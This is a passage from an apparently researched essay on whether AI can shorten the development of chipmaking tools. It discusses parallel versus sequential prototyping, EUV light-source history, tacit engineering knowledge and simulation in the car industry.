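If AI could use other data about the wafers to explain half of the variance, 200 would be enough. That would save 400 wafers in total, worth $8 million at the prices used above. But it would save only about six hours, because a fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month starts 400 in that time, and the chipmaker would still have to wait for the wafers to finish.

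Virtual metrology is meant to shorten the waits between steps by predicting a measurement from the tool's sensor data instead of taking it. It could help in cases like the change Fong followed through Intel's committees. Intel's furnaces process wafers for several hours at a time. Intel could either hold the next batch until someone had measured the last one, or start it at once and risk losing two batches instead of one. The committee chose to wait. A reliable prediction of the film's thickness would let the furnace start sooner with little added risk. Predictions are least reliable for a new tool, though, because nobody has yet taken the measurements the model has to learn from.

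Earlier detection would save the most time. In the example of four corrections at three months each, if AI could recognise three of the four defects in inspection images within two weeks, the corrections would take four and a half months instead of a year. This would work best for familiar defects, since a new one would still have to reach the final test at least once.

Paperwork also takes time. Fong's proposal needed an experiment to show that wafers gathered no extra particles while waiting inside the furnace. Intel had used the same racks for two generations of chips, so somebody may already have done the test, but Fong had no way to search the old proposals. Finding an earlier result would have saved a week. Language models are good at this kind of search, and a large fab with dozens of proposals a week might save many such weeks, though not all of them would get a new tool accepted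 sooner.

### When chips are scarce

A chip shortage strengthens the case for adopting a tool early. Suppose the better tool in the invented fab also raises output by 3%, at a time when customers will buy every chip. Three months of extra output is 4,500 wafers. If each brings in $15,000 after the cost of materials, the gain is $67.5 million, or $75 million with the $7.5 million saving included. Early adoption now pays as long as the chance of the $150 million fault is below 50%, instead of 5%. Scarcity also makes mistakes more expensive, because chip prices rise and the fab has no spare capacity to replace spoiled chips, but higher prices also increase the gain from extra output.

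The AI boom has already made customers less cautious in some ways. ASML is cutting the time to build and test an EUV machine from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16, partly by testing less. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said "customers are open to that", according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. Customers are also buying more upgrades for machines they already own. In a transcript published by AllMind, Dassen told investors that customers will take whatever raises productivity, particularly if it works instantly. He added that many upgrades are largely software and need little machine time.

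Chipmakers are buying new copies of proven machines and improvements to old ones, but they have been less willing to take a risk on a new kind of tool. TSMC put off adopting High-NA in the middle of the boom. ASML is also converting clean-room space from R&D to production, which could slow development of its next machine.

Toolmakers can make a new tool easier to accept by taking on some of the risk. Axcelis, which makes machines that fire ions into wafers, had four evaluation systems at customers' sites at the time of its annual report for 2025, so those customers could try the machines on their own wafers. A toolmaker could also pay for the wafers its machine spoils. In the example, that would cost at most $3 million for a three-month pilot on 2% of the fab's output, less than 1% of the price of a High-NA scanner.

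## Can money and parallel prototypes replace one-after-another iteration?

A toolmaker with enough money could build several prototypes at once instead of waiting for one to fail before starting the next. Each round would take as long as before, but the project might need fewer of them. This works well when engineers have several independent ideas and need only one to succeed, but much less well when every design has the same flaw or when engineers need the result of one experiment to design the next.

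### The arithmetic of parallel attempts

Suppose each prototype has a probability *p* of success and engineers build *k* independent ones per round. On average they need

$$\text{rounds} = \frac{1}{1-(1-p)^k}, \qquad \text{prototypes} = \frac{k}{1-(1-p)^k}$$

The table gives the results for *p* = 0.3.

| Prototypes per round | Average rounds | Average prototypes built |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
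| 2 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 1.03 | 10.3 |

Building five prototypes per round instead of one cuts the time by almost two-thirds and requires fewer than twice as many prototypes. Going from five to ten per round saves only another sixth of a round and requires four more prototypes.

Economists at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, studied this trade-off in the 1950s. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, concluded that parallel projects make most sense when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. In 1961 he illustrated this with a fighter aircraft, an example that Scherer (2011) reworked in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. In the example, a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that the design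 is good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it takes $100 million and 50 months.

Building two prototypes instead of one cuts the project's average cost from $90 million to $88 million and its average length from 58 months to 51. The second prototype pays for itself because it makes the Air Force less likely to end up with a bad design. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three prototypes are best. But adding prototypes could never get the project below 40 months, because even a good design needs 20 months to test and 20 to finish.

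Scherer noticed that Nelson had left out a cheaper option, which is to build one prototype and try another only if the first is poor. With up to three tries, the average cost falls to $80 million, but the project takes 66 months. So the Air Force can finish sooner, but only by spending more. Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) collected data on the same trade-off for 29 real product innovations.

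Engineers can also mix the two strategies. Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, worked out the best mix when exactly one of *N* candidate designs is right and a test settles the matter. If all candidates are equally likely, the best plan has roughly

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{1}{4} + \frac{2Nc}{d}} - \frac{1}{2}$$

rounds, where *c* is the cost of testing one design and *d* is the cost of the delay from one round. With ten candidates, and a prototype that costs as much as a round's delay, *R* is 4. Engineers should test four designs first, then three, then two, then the last one, and stop as soon as they find the right one. On average this takes two rounds and 6.5 prototypes, while testing one at a time takes 5.5 of each.

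Testing all ten prototypes at once is best only if each round's delay costs at least ten times as much as a prototype. For a $400 million scanner, the delay would have to cost at least $4 billion per round. The model is less helpful when tests are noisy. Loch and colleagues concluded in a 1999 draft that noise favours parallel testing, but they state the opposite in the abstract of the published paper.

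### Shared flaws and dependent steps

The figures in the table assume that the attempts are independent, which is often wrong. Suppose all five designs in a round depend on the same assumption, which has a 50% chance of being true, and each design has a 60% chance of working if it is true. Each design still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of the five works falls from 83% to 49%. Even a hundred such designs would not raise it above 50%, because they would all fail if the assumption were false.

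The San Diego team's year at 80 watts may have been an example of this. If feedback into the laser was the obstacle, five test sources with the same laser design would probably all have got stuck, even with five different tin targets.

Working in sequence also lets engineers use what they learn from one prototype to improve the next. Suppose a first attempt at something new has a 10% chance of success, but engineers learn enough from its failure to give the second attempt a 50% chance. Two prototypes built in sequence then have a 55% chance of producing at least one success, while five simultaneous first attempts have only a 41% chance. The team with five prototypes might learn more from its failures, but it would still need a second round to use what it learned.

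Some stages have to follow one another. Engineers can't learn which parts of a bright source wear out until someone has built one. If a tool must pass four such stages, and each prototype has a 30% chance of passing a stage, it needs 13.3 rounds on average with one prototype per round and 4.8 with five. Unlimited money would reduce this to four rounds. If each round takes six months, development takes 6.7 years, 2.4 years or two years, respectively.

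The number of designs engineers have to test also depends on how the parts interact. Loch and colleagues use the example of a door with three candidate latches and two candidate locks. If the latch and lock work separately, five tests cover everything. If they share parts, engineers may have to test all six combinations. With five modules and four candidates for each, engineers need 20 tests if the modules are independent and 1,024 if every combination behaves differently. A scanner is between these two cases, because engineers can test its modules separately but the modules still disturb one another.

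### Rival EUV light sources

Companies developed the EUV light source for chipmaking tools in parallel. In 2010 three were competing to supply it, according to IEEE Spectrum's *EUV's Underdog Light Source Will Have Its Day*. Cymer and the Japanese company Gigaphoton fired lasers at tin droplets. Xtreme Technologies, a German company owned by the Japanese lighting company Ushio, sent a powerful electric current through tin vapour. ASML designed its next scanner to accept either kind of source. It was hard to tell who was ahead because Gigaphoton's source produced 104 watts in very short bursts, while Xtreme's produced 34 watts continuously.

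Having three suppliers of EUV light sources did not keep the project on schedule. In late 2010, Lammers reported in *Race Intensifies To Develop EUV Source* that sources in the field were producing about 15 watts, while ASML's roadmap called for more than 250 in 2012. ASML shipped five of its six NXE:3100 scanners with Cymer's source and one with Xtreme's. In 2012 the power was only 7 to 10 watts, against a planned 100, according to Mizoguchi (2025) in *Today and Future of High Power EUV Source*. Sources reached 250 watts five years late. Cymer's and Xtreme's methods both made light from hot tin, so neither avoided the problem of debris.

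The competition did produce at least one important idea. In a Japanese national programme that ran from 2001 to 2011, Komatsu's researchers combined a pre-pulse from a solid-state laser with a main pulse from a carbon dioxide laser. They reached 50 watts, a record at the time. Mizoguchi stresses that this combination, now standard in powerful EUV sources, was a Japanese invention. It isn't clear whether Cymer learned it from the Japanese work or found it independently, so we don't know how much time the second programme saved.

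Rival companies also have reasons not to learn from each other. Ushio once also owned part of Gigaphoton, so it had a stake in both methods. When it acquired Xtreme, it gave up that share to avoid a conflict of interest, according to EEJournal (2015).

A backup has to stay commercially viable as well as work. Gigaphoton went on to demonstrate 330 watts, more than ASML had needed for volume production, but by then it had nobody to sell to, because ASML had bought Cymer and the Japanese scanner makers had left EUV. Gigaphoton closed its development site in 2022. Van Gerven's *Ushio sells its first EUV light source* reports that Ushio's source found a customer after 15 years of development, but for inspecting reticles.

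Parallel development probably mattered more at an earlier stage, when the industry was choosing between whole technologies. IBM and NTT worked on X-ray lithography, and Nikon on electron beams. Until 2001, ASML had a joint venture with Applied Materials to develop an electron-beam tool, according to VerWey. None of the three technologies that the 1997 task force ranked above EUV reached volume production, so the industry would have lost years if it had funded only its favourite.

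Several groups are again trying alternatives. AI Futures Project lists two that want to make EUV light with particle accelerators, xLight in the United States and a group linked to Tsinghua University in China. It also lists the American company Substrate, which is working on X-ray lithography.

### The Manhattan Project

Time mattered more than money in the American atomic bomb programme during the Second World War. According to Scherer, in 1942 the government backed five ways of producing the nuclear material, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four into production. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, skipped pilot plants and started building factories while the research continued. Physicists told him that their estimate of how much material a bomb needed could be wrong by a factor of ten.

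*The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) describes how this strategy nearly failed. By the summer of 1944, the favoured bomb design, which shot one piece of material into another, was still an option for uranium, but no enrichment method was working well enough to supply the material. The design turned out not to work with plutonium, because plutonium made in a reactor split spontaneously five times as often as the earlier samples and the bomb would have fizzled. That left the project without a workable design for a plutonium bomb.

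Two earlier decisions helped save the project. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, had kept a small group working on a backup design, which used explosives to crush a ball of plutonium. He reorganised the laboratory around this design within two weeks, and the project tested the bomb successfully a year later. The Navy had also been developing another enrichment method independently. Oppenheimer suggested using it to enrich the uranium slightly before feeding it into the other plants. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build a plant with 21 copies of the Navy's equipment. The enrichment methods had been competing until then, and Lenfle argues that combining them worked better than picking a winner.

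The Manhattan Project is good evidence that parallel work can save years when nobody knows which approach will succeed. But even with nearly unlimited money, the team could not discover the problem with reactor-made plutonium until a reactor had made some, in the spring of 1944. The project also doesn't show how money could shorten the work of making a tool reliable, because a scanner has to run for years and each bomb had to work only once.

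### SpaceX's test rockets

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, instead builds test rockets one after another and starts on the next ones before the last has flown. Between December 2020 and May 2021 it flew five prototypes of its Starship upper stage to high altitude. The first four were destroyed, one of them minutes after landing, and the fifth landed intact. SpaceX also abandoned three partly built prototypes because it had already improved the design.

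The flights themselves happened in sequence, so engineers could learn from each one. The company saved time by overlapping the building. If a prototype takes a time *B* to build and *T* to test and analyse, *N* rounds take

$$N(B+T) \text{ without overlap}, \qquad B + NT \text{ with overlap}$$

If four prototypes each take 12 months to build and three to test, the work takes 60 months in sequence and 24 months with overlapping builds. But a lesson from the first test can change the second prototype only if the relevant part isn't finished yet. If the lesson requires a new part that takes a year to make, the project is still delayed by most of that year.

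Building many test articles doesn't guarantee a short project either. The former ASML engineer fernandovd says reliable rocket landings took about ten years of trial and error, and that SpaceX came close to bankruptcy along the way.

### Why scanners are harder to multiply

At $400 million each, five High-NA scanners would cost $2 billion, more than a third of what ASML spent on R&D in 2025. ASML could afford that for an important project, particularly if customers helped pay, as they did in 2012, but it would have more trouble getting the parts.

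fernandovd writes that Zeiss, the laser maker Trumpf, Cymer and the module supplier VDL are all already working at full capacity. A new kind of scanner may also need mirrors that Zeiss has no equipment to make, as High-NA did. If five prototypes need five sets of mirrors from one new production line, the mirrors arrive one set after another, and so do the prototypes. A second production line would help, but somebody would have to build it before knowing whether the design works.

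The prototypes also need electricity, clean-room space and wafers. The carbon dioxide lasers for one EUV source draw more than a megawatt, according to Mizoguchi. Each prototype would take up clean-room space that ASML now uses for production. Chipmakers would have to supply wafers and process them through all the other steps before anyone could judge the results.

The same budget can therefore test more designs if it is spent on modules rather than whole machines. Fomenkov and colleagues report that ten NXE:3100 light sources, five of them at customer sites, ran for more than five years. Identical copies help to show how reliable a design is, but they test only that design. Testing five different droplet generators or mirror coatings on separate stands would explore more designs and cost far less than building five scanners. Etchers and deposition tools are also much cheaper than scanners,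 so their makers should find it easier to build several versions.

A toolmaker will still tend to build fewer prototypes than would be best for everyone. Scherer's calculations show that the ideal number of parallel attempts rises with the value of success, but a company counts only its own share of that value. Chipmakers and their customers get much of the rest. During an AI boom, a year's delay to a better scanner could cost chipmakers and their customers far more than it costs ASML, so they have a reason to pay for extra prototypes themselves.

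### Terafab and shorter rounds

Money can also shorten each round of iteration. Terafab, the chip complex that Musk announced in March 2026, is meant to put chip design, reticle making, wafer processing, packaging and testing on one site. fernandovd describes how this works today: a company in California may send a design to TSMC in Taiwan, which sends the test wafers to Malaysia for assembly, and the measurements come back weeks later. If the reticle has to change, the process starts again. Although he is skeptical of Terafab's production target, he thinks a single site could cut the time between design and feedback from months to weeks.

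Shorter rounds can save more time than extra prototypes. With five prototypes per round and six-month rounds, the project in the first table takes about 31 weeks. With one prototype at a time and six-week rounds, it takes about 20 weeks and needs only about half as many prototypes. Loch and colleagues also conclude, more generally, that when results come back faster, more of the testing should be done in sequence, because engineers can learn from each test.

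But Terafab's site would do less to shorten the waits inside the fab. In the earlier example of a 1,000-step process, queues at tools that were busy 85% of the time turned three weeks of processing into four and a half months. If the tools were busy only 50% of the time, the total would be six weeks. So Terafab could get results in weeks only by leaving expensive tools idle much of the time, at least on a separate development line. That would conflict with its aim of making as many chips as possible.

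The plan is also mainly about developing chips. A toolmaker would benefit if its engineers could put experimental machines into the line and see the results, as Applied Materials intends at its EPIC Center. Otherwise, Terafab would be one more customer that wants its tools to work on arrival. Chip companies used to do everything themselves, but fernandovd notes that they split up because no single company could afford to be world-class at every step.

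### What AI could add

AI would contribute most directly by doing engineering work. Five different prototypes need up to five times as much design work as one, and experienced tool engineers are scarce. If AI could do most of that work, the cost of each parallel attempt would fall to roughly the cost of its hardware. This could make many more attempts affordable for a module on a test stand, but it would make much less difference for a whole scanner.

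AI might also propose more varied designs, but there is little evidence either way. A thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake, just as a single organisation can favour one broad approach. Scherer warns that such similar attempts are worth less. In the shared-assumption example, the chance that at least one of five AI designs succeeds is 49% if they all rely on the assumption and 83% if they are independent. A toolmaker could give different models different starting assumptions, or tell some of them to avoid the favoured approach. It would still have to check that the designs differ in ways that matter physically.

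If AI gets better at choosing designs, parallel prototypes become less valuable. When a toolmaker builds one prototype at a time, raising each attempt's chance of success from 30% to 50% cuts the average number of rounds from 3.3 to 2.0. Building five at once then saves about one more round, compared with about two when the chance is 30%. A toolmaker with very good AI engineers might therefore build fewer prototypes than its rivals.

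AI could also read every result from every team, which no engineer has time to do. Scherer finds that the case for running teams in parallel gets stronger when they learn from one another. An AI with access to both the Navy's work and the Manhattan Project's might have suggested combining the enrichment methods before the summer of 1944. Such access is easy to arrange within one toolmaker but not between competitors. An AI at Cymer, like Cymer's engineers, would not have seen Gigaphoton's unpublished test results.

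## Can AI systems acquire the unwritten knowledge of tool engineers?

An AI with access to every drawing, test report and email at a toolmaker would still lack much of what the engineers there know. The chemist Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit, because "we can know more than we can tell". Later writers have extended the term to knowledge that people could put into words but haven't.

Some of this knowledge is merely unrecorded. Suppose a team rejected a mirror mount 15 years ago because it shook at one speed. The drawings show only the mount that replaced it, so a newcomer may well propose the old one again. Anyone from the team could explain the problem in five minutes, but the company may no longer be able to find them.

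Other knowledge is secret. A supplier may have a complete written recipe for polishing mirrors and still not show it to the toolmaker. An AI would need permission to read it, and greater intelligence wouldn't help much.

Another kind of unwritten knowledge is skill that is hard to describe. A technician aligning optics may notice from the way a spot of light drifts that she is about to turn a screw too far. If asked how she knew, she may only be able to say that it looked wrong. Forethought's point about chip researchers learning as apprentices is mostly about this kind of skill.

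### Copying a laser

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) is the classic study of unwritten knowledge. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at ordinary air pressure. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. Harry Collins, a sociologist, found them by asking each laboratory for the names of the others. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the North American laboratories that had helped them. The laser suited the study because it was easy to tell whether a copy worked.

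Somebody who had already built the simplest version of the laser could build another in a few days. But nobody Collins spoke to had built one from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on somebody from such a laboratory.

One missing detail was the length of a wire. Collins explained in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that people working from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the wire to the upper electrode too long, and its inductance, which slows changes in current, kept the laser from working. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. An AI that was good at electronics might have suspected the wire without seeing a working laser.

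Secrecy also played a part. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article always proves you have done something but never lets anyone else do it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing.

The experts were sometimes wrong about their own machine, too. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British group found this impossibly difficult, and Collins estimates that it could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to its neighbours. Another British group had succeeded with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group had succeeded with aluminium banister rail. An AI that had only interviewed the experts would have learned their mistake, but comparing several laboratories would probably have revealed it.

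Seven laboratories copying one device is a small sample. Practice could also sometimes replace contact, as two European laboratories built a more advanced version at most six months after the Canadians did.

Direct contact with experts doesn't always transfer unwritten knowledge quickly. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) follows physicists trying to measure the quality factor (Q) of sapphire, which indicates how long a vibrating crystal keeps ringing. A Moscow group had reported values of up to 400 million, but for about 20 years nobody in the West got above about 50 million. In 1998 a Glasgow team spent a week in Moscow, and then one of the Russians spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high reading.

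The team then spent three weeks trying 20 ways of hanging a crystal that the visitor had left behind. When they wrote to him about their poor results, he checked his notebook and found that the crystal was not as good as he had said. He came back in 1999 with another one, and after a further week they measured more than 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. The skill transferred, but it took several weeks of working side by side. An AI with access to the Moscow notebook could, however, have prevented the three weeks spent on the wrong crystal.

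### Copying a bomb

Nuclear weapons are closer to chipmaking tools in scale, and their designers relied heavily on computer models. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* draws on interviews he and Graham Spinardi held with American designers. By the late 1980s, they had programs of up to a million lines, but they still considered a prediction pretty good if it came within 25% of the measured explosive energy. They said a new designer needed five years to become useful. One designer tried to write a classified textbook of everything he knew but couldn't, because the subject was "too dynamic".

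Making the parts took judgement as well. For one metal joint, technicians had to tell when a surface was free of oxide by watching it turn shiny and then slightly hazy. None of the instruments the makers tried matched the human eye. Designers also had to decide whether small nicks and scratches on parts mattered, and at one laboratory they handled 150 to 200 such questions a month for each type of weapon.

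MacKenzie also describes how the Soviet Union copied the American plutonium bomb after a spy supplied a detailed diagram and description. The copy took four years, slightly longer than the original, and the head of the project said his scientists had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. This comparison exaggerates the role of missing skill, because the Soviet Union also had to build an industry to produce the plutonium.

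Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, is a clearer case in one respect, because its cleared staff could read everything that Los Alamos, the first laboratory, had written. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed, and it had no success until March 1955. But Livermore had chosen new designs, so inexperience was not the only reason for the failures.

MacKenzie acknowledges that the designers had an interest in stressing their own judgement, because some of them were resisting a ban on nuclear tests. He also concedes that other countries' first tests all seem to have worked, which counts against the strongest claims for tacit knowledge. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes the Nth Country Experiment, in which Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design a bomb from unclassified sources. They succeeded, which suggests that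 capable people can work out much of a design from books, but the experiment didn't test whether they could have made the parts.

This evidence fits the conclusion of Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that a weapons programme without tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop, but will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. In the build-test loop, this means a larger *N*. An AI that designed an etcher without knowing what etcher makers had learned from earlier machines would probably also succeed, after wasting some of the early rounds.

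### Former ASML engineers in Shenzhen

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes the closest current case, a Chinese EUV prototype. A team of former ASML engineers completed it in early 2025 by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. It fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but by December 2025 it had not produced a working chip. The government's target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

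The veterans included recently retired Chinese-born engineers, and some worked under false names. The project's sources considered the veterans all but indispensable. China had offered semiconductor experts abroad signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), so it evidently thought they had knowledge it could not get from documents or old machines.

It's harder to tell what the engineers contributed. An engineer who moves to Shenzhen brings skill, secrets and memories of what failed. The project's sources did not separate these, and an AI could get the memories far more easily than the skill. The prototype's main weakness is its optics, which ASML gets from Zeiss. That would make sense if the veterans knew light sources and system design but had never polished a mirror. However, China has also struggled to obtain the optical systems themselves, which would be enough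 to explain the weakness.

A 2021 survey by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, ranked technical know-how as China's main bottleneck in chipmaking equipment. According to AI Futures Project, the seven experts surveyed considered skilled people about as important as investment, blueprints and access to machines for inspection combined. The sample is small, and the experts were judging what China lacked, which may differ from what an AI would lack. CSET's *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* estimates that 1,100 Chinese nationals worked at foreign toolmakers at the time. Few returned to China, but those who did often got top jobs.

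The Shenzhen project is also making recordings of manual work that could be useful for training AI. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble parts of lithography machines. A camera films each desk, and anyone who successfully reassembles a part gets a bonus. Reuters does not report that anyone has trained an AI on the films, but they would show what people did with their hands, and the bonus records would show who succeeded.

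### What an AI could learn from

In his sapphire study, Collins lists five kinds of knowledge that people pass on through personal contact. The toolmaking examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of knowledge | Example | How an AI might get it |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed: the expert holds it back, or a journal has no room for it | The temperature of a coating step | Permission to read internal records |
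| Mismatched salience: the expert doesn't think to mention it, and the learner doesn't know to ask | One cable has to be short | Comparing machines that work with machines that don't |
| Ostensive: people can show it but not describe it | How a clean seal looks under a lamp | Images that an expert has labelled |
| Unrecognized: neither person knows that it matters | One technician always tightens the bolts in the same order | Video and sensor recordings, then trials |
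| Uncognized: people can do it without knowing how | Hearing that a pump is about to fail | Many recorded examples, or practice |

Service logs and design records are the easiest place to start. ASML's pilots with Mistral have shown that logs are enough to diagnose some faults. But a log may record only that a technician replaced a valve and the machine recovered, not why she suspected the valve. Companies could ask technicians to dictate their reasons as they work, which would cost little and be useful even without AI.

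Interviews could recover more, particularly from people about to retire. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) concludes from a study of tutoring that a language model may even be better than the experts at putting their methods into words. In one experiment, novice tutors read one of several guides to expert tutoring, some of them written by a language model, and then responded to five students' mistakes. Tutoring was a favourable case, though, because the experts worked in written conversations, so the transcripts contain nearly everything they did. A transcript of somebody aligning a mirror would leave out most of the work.

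Video would capture more of the manual work. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of smart glasses, lists what the glasses would need to do to help with skilled procedures: follow a written procedure step by step, notice errors early, help the wearer recover from them, and bring in a remote expert when necessary. One of the datasets it lists for this kind of work is named after IKEA furniture, but a scanner module is much harder to assemble than furniture. Video also misses some of what matters, such as how tight a fitting feels, though instrumented tools could record some of that.

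There is little evidence yet on whether AI guidance helps people with delicate physical work, and no toolmaker seems to have published a trial. The best test comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest and longest randomised trial of whether language models help novices with complex tasks in a real laboratory. It concludes that models' strong results on knowledge tests may overestimate how much they help at the bench. Participants in both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The paper suggests that demonstration may work better than text for teaching sterile technique, or how to judge cells' health by eye.

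Models have improved a lot since mid-2025, and a system that watches the work and demonstrates the next step might do much better than a chat window. ASML's technicians, who aren't novices, would also need less basic help and could make better use of technical answers. The trial still suggests that a model can be strong on theory but poor at teaching manual skill.

### From recordings to experiments

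Recordings alone will often not reveal which details matter. Suppose ASML had recorded 1,000 details of how technicians assembled each of its 48 EUV machines of 2025, and an AI looked for details that correlated with better overlay. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about 50 would seem to matter by chance, even if none did. Knowledge of physics would help the AI dismiss some of the 50, but it would need trials to test the rest.

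Such trials can require few tests. If exactly one of 50 details matters and its effect is obvious, an AI can find it in six tests by changing half of the remaining candidates each time. If each test is an alignment check that takes an hour, the search takes less than a working day. If the detail affects how long a tin droplet generator lasts, and each run takes 780 hours, six runs in a row take more than six months. Running six generators at once, each with a different combination of the details, could identify the one that matters in about a month. In practice, the lifetimes of such parts vary, so the AI would need more than six generators.

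This is probably how an AI would acquire knowledge that nobody recognizes as knowledge. It has an advantage over people because it can track hundreds of details that a technician would consider irrelevant, but somebody still has to carry out the trials.

### Who holds the data

No single company has all the records. ASML has about 5,100 suppliers, and each may have its own trade secrets. Zeiss makes its EUV optics in a subsidiary that works exclusively with ASML and is 24.9% owned by it. That stake does not necessarily entitle ASML to the polishing records, and Zeiss would lose much of its bargaining power by sharing them. Chipmakers have the data on what happens to wafers after they leave the tool, and they also have reason to keep their data from competitors.

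Even within the company, ASML told Reuters, only selected employees can access its EUV knowledge. AI Futures Project writes that China has hacked ASML and related institutions several times. The courts have been of limited use. ASML won an $845 million judgment in 2019 against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, but he filed for bankruptcy and continues to operate in Beijing.

An AI trained on all of ASML's records would put knowledge now divided among many people into one file that a thief could copy. ASML could instead train separate systems for optics, the light source and the stages, each with access only to its own records. That would be safer, but no single system could connect a drifting laser to a badly exposed wafer. CSET recommended in 2021 that the United States and its allies tighten export controls on technical data, and such controls could also restrict a model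 trained on that data.

Engineers may also withhold what they know. One of the laser scientists said to Collins that he always told visitors "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". An engineer who expects the AI to replace her has good reason to do the same, and the people training the AI might not notice what was missing.

### Can recording replace practice?

The optimistic view is that the main obstacle to AI systems acquiring tacit knowledge is a lack of data. Much work that once depended on tacit knowledge has since become routine. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA that at first worked only if a laboratory had a technician with "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine for it. Judging the metal surface, which only a human eye could do in the 1980s, looks like an easy task for a modern camera and a neural network, given enough images that the technicians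 had labelled.

AI could also change how skill spreads. MacKenzie contrasts a book, which anyone can copy, with tacit knowledge, which each new person has to build up again through practice or long personal contact. A neural network can have a skill that nobody, including its makers, can put into words, yet the company can copy it exactly. If one AI learned to judge scratches on parts as well as a designer with five years' training, every factory and service team could have that judgement the next day, and the company wouldn't lose it when staff retired.

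The opposing view is that recording works only for skills that somebody already has. The builders of the first atomic bomb had nobody to learn from, and recordings of older work could not have shown Zeiss how to make the High-NA optics. Even a repeated job may differ slightly, because batches of material vary and suppliers substitute slightly different parts. MacKenzie quotes weapons specialists who said that documents had never been exact enough to guarantee an identical copy, and that people in the factories learned to make up for what the documents lacked.

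AI systems could probably acquire most of the unwritten knowledge about existing machines, provided that the companies agree to share it. For the new parts of a new machine, somebody has to learn through practice. This practice takes place during the build-test rounds that a new tool needs anyway, so a forecast that already counts those rounds should not add a separate delay for acquiring unwritten knowledge.

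AI could also learn more from the practice than any one technician. If ten technicians each align ten modules, each has the experience of ten alignments, while an AI that watched them all has the experience of 100. This helps most once a toolmaker is building many copies, because with a single prototype and a single technician, the AI sees only the alignments that the technician does.

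## What happened when other hardware industries adopted simulation and AI?

Carmakers and aircraft makers have been replacing physical tests with computer models for decades. Their experience gives some idea of how much a whole project shortens when one part of it becomes much faster. People still did nearly all the thinking, so this experience is better evidence about simulation than about AI-directed engineering.

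### Crash tests and Chinese cars

Physical crash tests destroy prototypes that are slow and expensive to build, so engineers have good reason to simulate crashes first. *The impact of crash simulation on productivity and problem-solving in automotive R&D* traces how German carmakers' use of crash simulation developed in distinct stages over 35 years. BMW eventually reorganised its process so that engineers got their first physical test results only after the company had made the moulds and dies for series production. This removes the wait for early prototypes, but makes any fault that the simulation misses extremely expensive to fix. When BMW compared crash software in 2009, its main criterion was how well each program predicted real crashes.

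Regulators have also begun to accept some simulated results. According to BMW Group's *Hybrid homologation of the future* (2026), the company is the first carmaker to replace some physical approval tests in Germany with simulations, which officially count as equivalent. Simulation can therefore shorten certification too, though in this case only after decades of experience with crash simulation.

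The biggest recent change in car development times happened in China. The consultancy McKinsey estimates in *Automotive product development* that China's new electric-car makers take about 24 months from concept to launch, while other carmakers take 40 to 50 months or longer. It also uses company announcements, outside data and interviews to estimate how many months each cause of the difference can save.

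| Cause | Months saved |
|---|---|
| More virtual and automated testing | 9 to 11 |
| Developing software separately from hardware, with updates after sale | 3 to 10 |
| Making more parts in-house and involving suppliers earlier | 3 to 4 |
| Starting moulds and dies earlier, and using cheap ones for test parts | 1 to 4 |
| Fewer models, simpler cars and reused parts | 1 to 3 |
| Faster decisions and better project management | 1 to 3 |

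These savings add up to 18 to 35 months, but the actual gap is about 16 to 26, so some of them probably overlap. Testing accounts for half of the total at the low end of the estimates and just under a third at the high end. The saving from testing alone would shorten a programme of 40 to 50 months by 18 to 28%. McKinsey says Chinese carmakers do 65% of their testing virtually, compared with 40 to 50% elsewhere, so this saving comes from simulating more than rivals who already simulate a great deal.

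The figure for reused parts looks too low. A part carried over from a carmaker's last model needs less testing, and McKinsey may have counted some of that saving under testing. Executives quoted by TechSpot think the way Chinese carmakers work matters more than their technology, and Ford's head of Europe pointed to BYD's use of the same standard parts in several models.

McKinsey doesn't estimate how much of the gap comes from longer working hours. If Chinese engineers worked 20% more hours than their rivals (an invented figure) and progress depended only on hours worked, the rivals would need nearly 29 months to do what the Chinese engineers do in 24. Longer hours would then explain about five months of the gap. AI engineers would work around the clock, so other companies could use them to match this part of the advantage.

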